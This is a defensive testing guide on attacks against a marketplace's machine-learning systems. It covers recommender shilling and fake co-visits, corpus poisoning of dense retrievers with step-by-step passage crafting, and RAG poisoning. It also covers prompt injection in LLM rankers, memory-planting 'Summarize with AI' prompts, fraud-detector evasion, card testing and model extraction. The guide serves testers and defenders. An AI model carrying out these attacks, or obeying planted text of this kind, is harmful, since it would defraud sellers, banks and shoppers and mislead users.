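The tester therefore needs to add likely triggers. For the image classifier, these include stickers, borders and logos placed on forbidden items. For the support assistant, they include the marketplace's own name, brand names, file paths, rare characters and very long messages. Comparing the new version with the previous one on the same inputs makes a sudden change easier to spot. If a trigger causes no bad behaviour in 1,000 tries, the true rate for that trigger is probably below 0.3%, but this does not rule out triggers that nobody tried.

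After these checks, the two models get different entries in the threat map. An assistant that retrains on customers' chats can rate above medium if the attack is profitable, because real attackers have already poisoned a chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues list no real incident involving an image classifier, so under the rating rule the marketplace's classifier stays at medium or below unless a single success would cost more than the owner's limit.

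## Testing a ranker for manipulation

The marketplace's image classifier and support assistant finish training before anyone uses them, but the ranker's inputs soon become training data. Anyone with an account can supply those inputs, which include clicks, ratings and listings. If a seller pays someone to click on a product, the product's "clicks this week" figure rises and the ranker moves it up the page the same day, which is an evasion attack. The same payment also poisons the ranker, because at the next retraining the clicks count as evidence of what shoppers like.

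The effects can also outlast the fake activity, because a product near the top of the page gets more real clicks, which help keep it there. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards whatever prediction the system showed them. A tester should therefore measure each attack immediately and again after retraining, and record the first result under evasion and the second under poisoning.

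### Ten fake ratings

Suppose a product has 20 ratings that average 3.2 stars, and the seller buys 10 fake five-star ratings. The average rises to (20 × 3.2 + 10 × 5) / 30 = 3.8 stars.

Many sites reduce this effect by adding a *prior*, a number of imaginary ratings at a typical value. With *n* real ratings averaging *x*, and a prior of *m* ratings at *μ*, the score is

(*nx* + *mμ*) / (*n* + *m*)

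With a prior of 50 ratings at 3.5, the product starts at 3.41 and the ten fake ratings raise it only to 3.61. The seller would need 23 fakes to reach 3.8.

The prior can change the rating in the threat map. In an invented example, each fake rating costs the seller €23 (€20 for the account and €3 lost on a purchase), and a score of 3.8 brings in €1,500 of extra profit. Without the prior, the seller spends €230 and the ratio of gain to cost is 6.5, which is high. With it, the seller spends €529 and the ratio is 2.8, which is medium.

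### Fake profiles

Most recommenders do more than average the ratings. In *collaborative filtering*, the system predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users. The oldest kind looks for the user's "nearest neighbours", the people whose past ratings most resemble theirs, and predicts

*p*(*u*, *i*) = *r̄*(*u*) + Σ *w*(*u*, *v*) · (*r*(*v*, *i*) − *r̄*(*v*)) / Σ |*w*(*u*, *v*)|

Here *r̄*(*u*) is user *u*'s average rating, *r*(*v*, *i*) is neighbour *v*'s rating of item *i*, and *w*(*u*, *v*) measures how similar the two users are. An attacker creates accounts that resemble many real users and gives the target item five stars from each.

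Lam and Riedl tested this on a million film ratings by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts, each of which rated every film and gave top marks to 22 target films. For the other films, "random" accounts drew ratings from the site's overall distribution, while "average" accounts centred ratings on each film's own average, which many sites publish. The researchers counted how many of the 22 targets appeared in a user's top 40, because the typical visitor stopped looking at about that point.

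| Fake accounts | Targets in the average user's top 40, user-based system | Same, item-based system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 25 random | 4.6 | 0.60 |
| 100 random | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 25 average | 7.9 | 0.62 |
| 100 average | 11.5 | 0.52 |

The item-based system predicts a user's rating of an item from that user's own ratings of similar items. Fake accounts can change which items count as similar, but their five-star ratings never enter the prediction directly. This probably explains why the attack had so much less effect.

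The same methods can push a rival down. One hundred "average" accounts cut the targets' appearances by 75% in the user-based system and by 71% in the item-based one. The cruder "random" accounts instead made the targets appear more often in the item-based system.

None of these attacks raised the system's average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars. An owner who monitors only overall accuracy would see almost no change, even when the average user's top 40 included 11 planted films.

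The number of accounts an attack needs probably depends more on how many real ratings the target has than on how many users the site has, because the system chooses neighbours only from people who have rated the target. The 25 accounts in this experiment were 0.3% of the users, but a site with ten million users would not necessarily need the same percentage. A few accounts may be enough to attack an obscure product on a site of any size. However, accounts that rate all 3,404 films are easy to spot, and Lam and Riedl did not try to hide them.

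### Optimised profiles

*Matrix factorisation* replaced nearest neighbours in many recommenders. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training chooses the numbers that best fit the known ratings.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) treats the attack as a two-level problem like the one for poisoned images, except that the attacker adjusts fake ratings to raise the target's predicted rating as far as possible. The attacker can add only a limited number of accounts, each rating a limited number of items. An optional term rewards the attacker for leaving users' other recommendations unchanged, which makes the attack less noticeable.

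In the most effective version of the attack, each fake account rated randomly chosen films, and a simple statistical test could distinguish these accounts from real ones. A second version made the fake ratings more like those of ordinary users. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer found a clear difference. Avoiding detection on a real platform would be harder, because the platform would also check devices, payment cards and timing.

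Unlike an ordinary seller, this attacker has the full training data and knows the algorithm. The experiments also measured predicted ratings and prediction error, so an owner can't learn from them how often shoppers would see the target. *Top-N* attacks aim to put the target in more shoppers' recommendation lists. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) introduced one for matrix factorisation. The attack first identifies the real users who have the most influence on the target's recommendations.

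The test report should give the share of real users who were recommended the target before and after the attack, as well as the multiple, because a large multiple can still mean a small share. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender that works on a graph of users and items. With fake users equal to 1% of the total, the system recommended a target to 580 times more real users in certain scenarios. If one user in 100,000 saw the target before, that increase would bring the share to only about 0.6%.

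### Fake co-visits

Lists headed "People who viewed this also viewed" need no ratings at all. The system counts how often people visit two items in the same session, then divides by a function of each item's popularity:

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *w*(*i*, *j*) / *f*(*w*(*i*), *w*(*j*))

YouTube's published method uses the product of the two view counts for *f*, and Amazon's uses the square root of that product. Either way, an unpopular item needs relatively few shared visits to score well.

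Suppose a seller wants an item with 100 views to appear beside a popular one. The last item on the popular item's list has 4,000 views, 200 of them from visits that also included the popular item. If the system divides the number of shared visits by the product of the two items' view counts, the seller needs only six fake shared visits, because 6/106 is larger than 200/4,000. If it divides by the square root of that product, the seller needs 38. YouTube's method also excludes items below a minimum number of views.

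Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested this attack on live services for three weeks, using one computer and a VPN subscription of about $10 a month. Their program opened pairs of pages in the same session, about 2,400 times every 12 hours on YouTube. On average, each of 20 target videos appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. On Yelp, a target restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others. On LinkedIn, five real accounts put a target profile on about 15 more lists. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the team opened ten accounts there.

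This is the best evidence that cheap manipulation has worked on commercial recommenders, but it covers only items' positions in lists, not the clicks or sales that followed, and the platforms may have changed since 2017. A marketplace can still use the results to set priorities. Lists based on purchases are much harder to attack than lists based on views because each fake purchase costs money, which is why the team didn't attack them.

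### Planted passages in search

Text search can also be attacked. A *dense retriever* converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, multiplies them together to get a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring passages. An attacker can plant a passage written to score well for many queries. Researchers call this "corpus poisoning", although it changes the collection being searched, not the model's parameters.

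Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built such passages from a sample of queries:

1. Start with 50 tokens of ordinary text.
2. Pick one token at random and use the retriever's gradient to list promising replacements.
3. Try the replacements, and keep the best one if it raises the passage's average similarity to the queries.
4. Repeat 5,000 times. To make several passages, group similar queries and write one passage for each group.

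The attack succeeded if a planted passage reached the top 20 results for a query that the attacker had not seen. One planted passage in a corpus of 2.6 million was enough for 84.2% of queries against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples. Against DPR, which was trained on labelled question-passage pairs, 50 passages succeeded for only 18.8% of queries. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded for at least half of the queries against every dense retriever in the main test.

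Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and largely confirmed the results. Against Contriever, one passage succeeded for 80.1% of queries. The exception was a fine-tuned version of Contriever, where one passage succeeded for 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. They suspected a typing error, but the original team had not replied to them. They also cut the time to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, so computing time is no longer much of a barrier.

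Both teams found that passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another. Passages that Zhong and colleagues made for Contriever affected fewer than 0.5% of queries on its fine-tuned version. A marketplace that uses a public retriever unchanged gives every seller white-box access to it. Fine-tuning it privately would stop sellers from reusing passages made for the public version, but it wouldn't stop someone who could query the system and adapt their passages.

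The passages also look strange, and their embeddings can be unusually long. When the 2025 team attacked Contriever without knowing any queries, the planted embeddings had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. A long embedding gets a high similarity score with many queries at once, so checking embedding length would be a first filter that needs little computation.

This attack failed completely against keyword search in the 2023 tests, where the best passage the method could produce was the word "what" repeated 50 times. But these passages had to match many unrelated queries. A seller who cares about one search phrase can repeat its words in the listing, much as the attacker does in an example from *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026).

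### Text written to sway a language model

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The attacker has to get a document retrieved and also get the model to base its answer on it. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack, combines text that resembles the question with a passage that states the false answer. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, but in an influential test the attacker planted five documents per question and the system retrieved only five, so the model might have been given only planted documents.

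*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports a more realistic test, with one planted document for each of 921 questions and the correct evidence also available. Each planted document followed a later attack, CorruptRAG. It contained no instructions, but claimed that many outdated sources were wrong and that the latest data confirmed the false answer. Without an attack, two systems using the same model each answered about 92% of questions correctly. Among the questions each system had answered correctly, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time when the model received ten passages in one prompt, and 24.4% of the time when it could examine a much larger set of passages piece by piece.

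The gap suggests that giving a model more evidence to compare can help a lot. The gap may be smaller against an attacker who knows the design, since Korn didn't tailor the document to each system. Extra checking can also stop a system from answering. A design in which ten copies of the model debated the evidence failed to answer 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted anything, although Korn's version differed somewhat from the original.

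Some shopping assistants use a language model as the ranker. The model reads the shopper's request and a dozen product descriptions, then outputs a ranking. A seller can put a hidden instruction in the description, which is ordinary prompt injection, or write persuasive claims such as "recent tests have overtaken older reviews of rival brands". Korn measured answers to factual questions, so the 81.9% is weak evidence of how far such a claim would move a product in the ranking. It does show that a filter for hidden instructions isn't enough.

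The marketplace can measure how far wording alone moves a product in the ranking. The tester takes a product in the middle of the list and changes only its wording, keeping its price, ratings and specifications the same. The model may favour products because of their position in the prompt, so the tester should shuffle the products and repeat each comparison many times. If an honest rewrite moves the product up two places and a rewrite with unsupported claims moves it up six, the marketplace needs a defence against the extra four places.

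### Attempts and effects on live services

People were manipulating recommendations for commercial gain long before language models. Lam and Riedl mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to using quotes from film critics who didn't exist, that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that eBay users bought good feedback from one another. These cases don't show how much anyone's sales rose, but they do show that sellers have a motive and act on it, which is enough to lift the research-only limit in the rating rule for fake feedback.

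The same gap affects the most prominent recent case, which Microsoft (2026) described in February as "AI recommendation poisoning". Companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. Under the definitions used here, this is indirect prompt injection with a lasting effect rather than poisoning, because nobody retrains the model.

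Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in links sent by email. All 31 companies were real businesses, and at least one sold security products. Free tools, including a software package called CiteMET, generate the buttons. CiteMET's creator told de Wet (2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*) that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

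Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Its researchers used a fictional website to show that an assistant could save such an entry. The story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a manipulated recommendation is imagined. Microsoft adds that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The evidence suggests that the attack takes attackers little effort, but any estimate of their expected gain in a threat map would be a guess.

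### Detection and what it costs new sellers

Detectors look for groups first, because one fake account seldom has much effect. Accounts that share a device, a card or a delivery address are suspicious, as are accounts that rate the same few products. Yang, Gong and Cai also suggest watching for an unpopular item that suddenly gains many shared visits.

They also tried to avoid such checks, as a real attacker would. Their program waited random intervals, mixed different items, switched between more than 100 VPN servers and chose pairs of items that a real shopper might view together. According to Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, most detectors assume the owner already knows certain properties of the attack. A test should therefore include an adaptive attack as well as known fakes.

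Robust aggregation limits the damage from undetected fake accounts, but the standard statistical tools can fail on small samples. Suppose the 20 real ratings in the earlier example were two ones, three twos, seven threes, five fours and three fives. Adding ten fake fives raises the median from 3 to 4. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings, rises from 3.25 to 4.06, more than the plain average does. These tools work when fakes are a small minority, but here they are a third of the ratings. If the marketplace recognises that the ten accounts share a device and counts them as one vote, the average rises only to 3.29.

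Hiding information can also weaken an attack. In a simulation by Yang, Gong and Cai, showing view counts only in steps of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer calculate how many fake visits each item needed.

Many of these defences disadvantage honest newcomers. With the prior of 50 ratings at 3.5, a new product with ten genuine ratings averaging 4.8 scores 3.72 and ranks below an established one with 500 ratings averaging 4.0, which scores 3.95. The new product needs 27 ratings averaging 4.8 to overtake it, which may take months if it is listed far down the page. A smaller prior would help honest newcomers and cheats equally. The marketplace could instead reserve a few places on each page for new products and rank them by the behaviour of randomly chosen shoppers.

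Detectors also flag honest new sellers, since a successful launch produces a burst of ratings from new accounts. If 40 of 2,000 new sellers buy fake ratings, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 36 cheats and 98 honest sellers. Automatic bans would also let attackers get a rival banned by buying obvious fake ratings for it. It is safer to discount suspicious ratings quietly and leave penalties to a human investigator.

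### What to record

The tester should use dummy products or a copy of the system where possible, so that real shoppers don't see the results. For each attack, the record needs:

- **Exposure.** The share of shoppers who see the target in the first *k* places, before and after, with *k* set by how far shoppers actually scroll. The places that honest products lose belong here too.
- **Effort.** The number of accounts, fake actions and days, the total cost, and what the attacker knew about the system.
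- **Duration.** Exposure on the first day, after retraining, and after the marketplace removes the fake activity.
- **Search and answers.** The share of queries that return a planted passage, and whether the correct evidence is still there. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) also measures how often a model adopts the planted claim separately from how often it is correct, because a model can give a wrong answer that has nothing to do with the attack.
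- **Harm to honest sellers.** The share of them that the detector flags, and how long a good new product takes to reach the first page with and without the defence.

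## Testing a fraud detector for evasion and poisoning

Like a ranker, a fraud detector learns from what customers do, but its mistakes cost money directly. Its input is tabular data, with rows of facts about payments, and a realistic test can change only the facts a thief controls. Fraud is rare, so the detector has few examples of it to learn from, and the correct labels for the frauds it misses arrive late.

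Attackers in image research usually look for the smallest change that fools the model. A card thief doesn't care how large the change is and wants to take as much money as possible before somebody blocks the card. Cutting a €400 payment to €40 may get it approved, but a thief who did this every time would earn little despite a high success rate. A test of a fraud detector should therefore report the money taken as well as the success rate.

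### One million payments

Suppose the marketplace handles 1,000,000 payments a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its scorer has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 800 frauds and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 999,000 honest payments. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 800/5,795, or 13.8%. Now suppose thieves learn to evade the scorer and it catches half as many frauds. Each missed fraud costs €220, as assumed earlier.

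| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 400 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 600 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Loss from missed frauds | €44,000 | €132,000 |
| Review time per fraud caught, at 5 minutes per alert | 36 minutes | 67 minutes |

Losses triple, but alerts fall by only 7%, so a manager watching the review queue would hardly notice. Accuracy is even less useful, because it falls only from 99.48% to 99.44%, and a scorer that approved every payment would reach 99.9%.

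### Payments that exist only on paper

A tester who ran an image attack on the fraud scorer would treat every column as freely adjustable. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call this a feature-space attack because it changes the numbers the model receives. A problem-space attack changes the real object, here the payment, and the owner's software then calculates the numbers from it.

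The scorer would probably approve a row showing a €90 payment from a three-year-old account with 40 purchases in the past year. The row is consistent, but a thief whose account is two days old could not make that payment. Other rows are impossible for anyone, such as one with two payments in the past week and only one in the past month.

Let *z* be the original payment, φ the calculation that turns payments into features, *x* = φ(*z*) the original row, and *T* the thief's actions. Then

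φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

Here δ is the change the thief wanted and η is the set of side effects. Suppose a thief takes over an account with four past payments averaging €50 and wants to spend €400. One feature divides the amount by the account's average payment, which gives 8. To lower this ratio to 4, the thief first makes four payments of €150, which raise the average to €100. But those payments also raise the number of payments that day from zero to four and the day's spending from zero to €600. Either change could raise the fraud score by more than the lower ratio reduces it.

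Pierazzi and colleagues list four limits on a realistic attack. In payment fraud, the thief can take only certain actions, must still end up with goods worth reselling, must not make an investigator suspicious, and must get past checks outside the model, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of features, which a thief can't. Proving that no permitted change to the row evades the scorer would therefore rule out a problem-space attack within those limits, but finding a change that works doesn't show that a thief could make it. Tight limits don't always stop an attacker. In tests on Android malware, their program needed only a few minutes on average to produce a working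 app that evaded detection.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tried feature-space attacks on bank transfers. A simple gradient attack evaded their own neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds evaded a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the same data. Some of the altered rows may not match any possible transfer, so even the 16.1% figure assumes an insider who can insert finished rows into the bank's system.

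*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers have developed most attacks against static systems, whereas many real applications process a continuous stream of data. Each attempt a thief makes becomes part of the history that the detector uses to judge the next one.

### Stealing from a bank with and without inside knowledge

For their main experiment, Carminati and colleagues altered raw transfers instead of finished rows. They added synthetic frauds to one bank's data, about 549,000 transfers from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Their simulated thief has malware on the victim's device, can see a month of past transfers and can send new ones, but fully controls only the amount and the time. The thief tests each transfer on a substitute detector before sending it, and drops any that the substitute flags. The bank flags the 1% of transfers with the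 highest scores, about as many as its staff can review.

In the plan with the most money at stake, the thief tries to send five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts, or €24 million in total. "No knowledge" in the table means that the thief trained the substitute on the older data with different features.

| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds caught | Thief's transfers caught, no knowledge | Taken, no knowledge | Taken, full knowledge |
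|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 38% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 12% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 93.6% | 13% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 46.2% | 2% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
| Active learning (partly trained on analysts' feedback) | 89.7% | 16% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 11.5% | 25% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

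The results for the random forest and XGBoost are the most worrying, because both caught ordinary frauds well. Banksealer was weak before any attack, partly because the team kept the bank's settings instead of tuning it.

The thief with full knowledge was never caught but, by sending only transfers that were certain to pass, stole less against three of the detectors. Against the random forest, these were 32% of the planned transfers, compared with 70% for the thief with no knowledge. Knowing only how the bank calculated its features helped little. Against the neural network, for example, it raised the share of transfers that got through from 88% to 93%.

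The amounts probably overstate what a bank would lose. Carminati and colleagues added up every transfer that got through, including any sent after the detector had flagged another from the same account, even though a real bank might have frozen the account by then. The random forest flagged at least one transfer in 68% of the attacked accounts, and the researchers concluded that this risk of detection would deter a real thief.

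Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) adapted the image methods in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They left unchanged the fields that an attacker can't edit and adjusted the attack to the detector's decision threshold. They reported a 100% success rate and, after a trial on a production system, warned of a possible serious threat. That rate shows that the frauds could be altered to get approved, but a thief who loses a card with each failed try might never find an alteration that works.

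Testers who want ready-made attacks can start with the public library from *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024). The paper compares over 200 deep-learning models and seven defences on five tasks from finance, healthcare and security. Its attack, CAA, combines gradient steps with a search. Many fraud scorers consist of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so only the search part would work on them.

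### Detectors that follow connections

Some detectors score connections as well as single payments. They build a graph that links accounts, cards, devices and addresses that appear in the same payment. A graph neural network then scores each account partly by its neighbours, so a new account on a known fraudster's phone starts with a poor score.

A thief can try to dilute links to fraudulent accounts by adding clean ones. Suppose the score is the share of linked accounts known to be fraudulent. If two of four are, adding six clean accounts on the same phone lowers the score from 50% to 20%. At €20 each, the six accounts cost €120, as much as the thief earns from two successful frauds. But having so many accounts on one phone is also suspicious, and switching to a second-hand phone might cost less.

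The thief can't delete a link that the marketplace has already recorded, so a test that adds and removes links freely would repeat the mistake of the feature-space attack. The tester should allow only links that a purchase, a log-in or a new account could create, and should count the cost of each.

### Card testing

In *card testing*, a criminal with a list of stolen card numbers makes small payments, or saves the cards to an account, to see which ones still work. In a related attack called enumeration, the criminal has incomplete card details and guesses the rest. If the criminal knows the card number, 60 possible expiry months and a three-digit security code leave 60,000 combinations, and a program can spread the guesses over many shops.

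Testing cards this way is black-box probing with label-only access, although the criminal mainly learns about the cards. If the criminal also varies the amount, device or address, it becomes a search for ways to evade the scorer. A specific refusal such as "wrong security code" helps the criminal do both, because it shows whether the cardholder's bank or the marketplace refused the payment. Using one general message for every refusal reveals less.

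Limits on tries per card don't stop an attacker who uses each card once, but totals across all payments can reveal the attack. Suppose the marketplace handles 33,000 payments a day and declines 3% of them, about 1,000. If a gang tests 5,000 cards in a night and 80% of them no longer work, the day's declines rise to about 5,000 and the rate to 13%. A slower gang would cause a smaller jump. The tester should record how many working cards an attacker could confirm at various speeds before the marketplace reacted.

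A successful card test can also help the criminal later. If the cardholder overlooks a €1 charge, the card has an undisputed purchase on record, so a larger payment looks less unusual. The €1 charge also enters the training data labelled as legitimate.

### How missed fraud becomes training data

Any fraud that the scorer misses can enter the training data in the same way:

1. The thief makes a payment, and the scorer approves it.
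2. Nobody has disputed it by the time of the next retraining, so the software labels it legitimate.
3. The new scorer learns that payments of this kind are safe.
4. The thief makes larger or more frequent payments, and the scorer misses some of those too.

In the one-million-payment example, suppose cardholders have disputed a quarter of the missed frauds by the time the marketplace retrains. Before the evasion, 150 of the month's 1,000 frauds enter the training set labelled legitimate. Afterwards, 450 do, and the other 550 are labelled correctly. This kind of poisoning earns the thief money from the start, so the thief doesn't need to pay for the harmless purchases assumed in the fraud scorer's row of the threat map.

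*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated the loop over two months of bank transfers, with retraining every one or two weeks. The thief chose 30 victims and imitated their usual amounts and times. Before sending a transfer, the thief checked it on a substitute detector and lowered the amount until the substitute accepted it. After each retraining, the thief tried to take more. The bank protected a victim only if the detector flagged one of the thief's transfers.

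The next table shows the results for a thief who knew nothing about the detector and raised the amounts quickly, while the detector was retrained every two weeks. The last column shows the effect of a defence the team designed.

| Detector | Victims protected | Taken, no defence | Taken, with the team's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 84% | €62,549 | €54,517 |
| Random forest | 91% | €65,107 | €4,330 |
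| Logistic regression | 70% | €238,913 | €36,243 |
| XGBoost | 71% | €264,530 | €0 |
| Neural network | 60% | €273,443 | €151,071 |
| Support vector machine (another weighted sum) | 57% | €349,876 | €30,637 |

Without the defence, the median time before the detector caught a fraudulent transfer ranged from 4 to 10 days. The thief could keep stealing for weeks from victims the detector never protected. A thief with full knowledge was never caught and took up to €1,029,231.

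These results show that a thief can profit from repeated evasion, but they are weaker evidence about poisoning. Some of the growth in losses must come from the thief asking for more, and the study can't separate this from the effect of retraining because every detector it tested was retrained on the missed frauds. The simulated bank also never learned of a missed fraud from its customers. Card payments should be somewhat safer in this respect, because disputes eventually correct many of the labels.

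The detectors also had false-positive rates of 4.4% to 9.4%, higher than most shops could tolerate. At the marketplace's volume, those rates would mean about 44,000 to 94,000 false alarms a month. A scorer limited to a 0.5% false-positive rate would probably miss more of the thief's payments.

### Which defences helped

The defence takes honest transfers from the training data and changes the details a thief can't easily imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. It keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would copy. The current detector then scores the altered transfers, and any it misses go into the training set with the label "fraud".

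The defence worked best for XGBoost. It was unreliable for the active-learning system, where the thief took 32% more in one test. Against a thief who knew everything, including how the defence worked, it reduced the amount taken by between 18% and 84%, but the detectors still caught none of the transfers. The same team designed both the attack and the defence, and a thief with different tactics might do better.

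Two standard defences brought no consistent benefit. These frauds resembled the victims' normal transfers, so there was little for anomaly detection to find. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, which comes from work on image models, was possible only for the neural network. Against the network trained this way, the thief with no knowledge stole 13% more and the thief who knew the features stole 4% less. Three simulations per setting are too few to make much of either difference.

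The team's own defence raised false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. For the marketplace, the larger increase would mean about 4,130 extra false alarms a month. If the defence fully restored the 400 lost catches, it would save €88,000, so it would be worth using only if a false alarm cost less than about €21. With the smaller increase, the limit would be about €132. Many shops lose a sale when they block an honest payment, so a false alarm could easily cost more than €21.

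The marketplace can also delay some labels, though Paladini and colleagues did not test this. It can add confirmed frauds to the training set at once and hold back undisputed payments until most complaints would have arrived. The scorer would then learn more slowly about legitimate changes in shopping, such as those during a holiday sale, and might flag more legitimate purchases.

### Why the evidence is thin, and how to run a replay test

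Payment records are private, so researchers depend on the few banks that share them. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier attack that imitated customers' habits, and it shares several authors with both of the bank studies above. Each of those two studies used transfers from a single bank between 2012 and 2015. In both, the thief's substitute model often learned from the same bank's older data, which probably made the attack easier.

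Most of the frauds were artificial too. At most about 13% of the frauds in the 2014–15 data that Paladini and colleagues used were real. The rest followed patterns that banking experts had approved, and a detector trained on them may perform quite differently against real thieves.

A bank or marketplace has the data that outside researchers lack and can replay its own history on a separate copy of the system:

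1. Choose a date several months ago. Restore the scorer as it was then, with only the labels known at that time.
2. Run the following weeks' payments through it in order. Use the labels known today to count catches, false alarms and money lost.
3. For each confirmed fraud, list what the thief could have changed, at what cost, and what was fixed.
4. Change the raw payment within those limits and let the normal software recalculate every feature. Keep failed tries in the history, and retire a card when a real bank would have blocked it.
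5. Show the simulated thief only what the checkout page reveals. Record success within 1, 5 and 20 tries, and the money taken before the first block.
6. Continue through several retrainings in three versions. One gives missed frauds the labels known at the time, one gives them the correct labels immediately, and one never retrains.
7. Repeat the test with any proposed defence, keeping the number of alerts the same so that a more suspicious scorer doesn't look better just because it flags more.

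Comparing the first two versions in step 6 shows how much damage the late labels do. The third version shows what the marketplace would lose by not retraining at all.

Nobody knows for certain whether the blocked payments in old records were fraudulent. The marketplace can reduce this uncertainty by approving a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block. In the one-million-payment example, that is about 58 payments a month, eight of them fraudulent, at a cost of roughly €1,760. Replay also can't show what a thief would have tried next after a refusal. The tester has to supply those moves, and fraud investigators will usually think of better ones than a search program will.

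## Extracting a classifier, ranker or fraud model through its API

A good copy of the fraud scorer would let a thief test payments privately instead of losing a card with each refusal. Attackers usually make such a copy through the model's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive answers.

### What the copy is for

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals of extraction. A rival marketplace that wants a free image classifier needs *task accuracy*, meaning that the copy classifies photographs correctly. An attacker who wants to exploit the original model's mistakes needs *fidelity*, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. *Functional equivalence*, the hardest goal, requires the copy to match the original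 on every possible input.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If the original and the copy each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, with no overlap, both are 90% accurate but they agree on only 800.

Training a copy on the original's answers can also only get so close to the original. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a model that classifies small pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the original's exact training images and settings. The copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial ones and 60.2% of random noise. Fixing every random choice the researchers could control raised agreement on test pictures only to 93.7%, because graphics chips introduce small variations. An attacker who wants functional equivalence therefore has to calculate the original's parameters instead of learning them through training.

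### Three queries for three unknowns

Logistic regression, a simple and common kind of scorer, is the easiest model to calculate. With two features, the score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)))

Suppose *x*₁ is the amount of a payment and *x*₂ is the age of the account, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Taking ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) undoes the curve and leaves *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, so every answer becomes a linear equation:

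| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Answer | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0180 | −4 | *w*₂ = −4 − (−1) = −3 |

The attacker now has the whole model. In general, *d* features take *d* + 1 queries, however much data the owner trained on.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Extracting a two-class logistic model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every tested input. They also extracted models from Amazon's commercial service, which charged $0.0001 per query. The largest took 1,485 queries, or about 15 cents. The researchers had trained all the target models in their own accounts, so the results show that the interface leaked enough information to copy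 a model but aren't evidence that anyone had stolen a customer's.

Rounding the answers to one decimal place seems to stop the attack. The three answers become 0.3, 0.7 and 0.0, and the last has no finite logarithm. The attacker can conclude only that *w*₁ is between about 1.2 and 2.2 and *w*₂ is below about −1.8.

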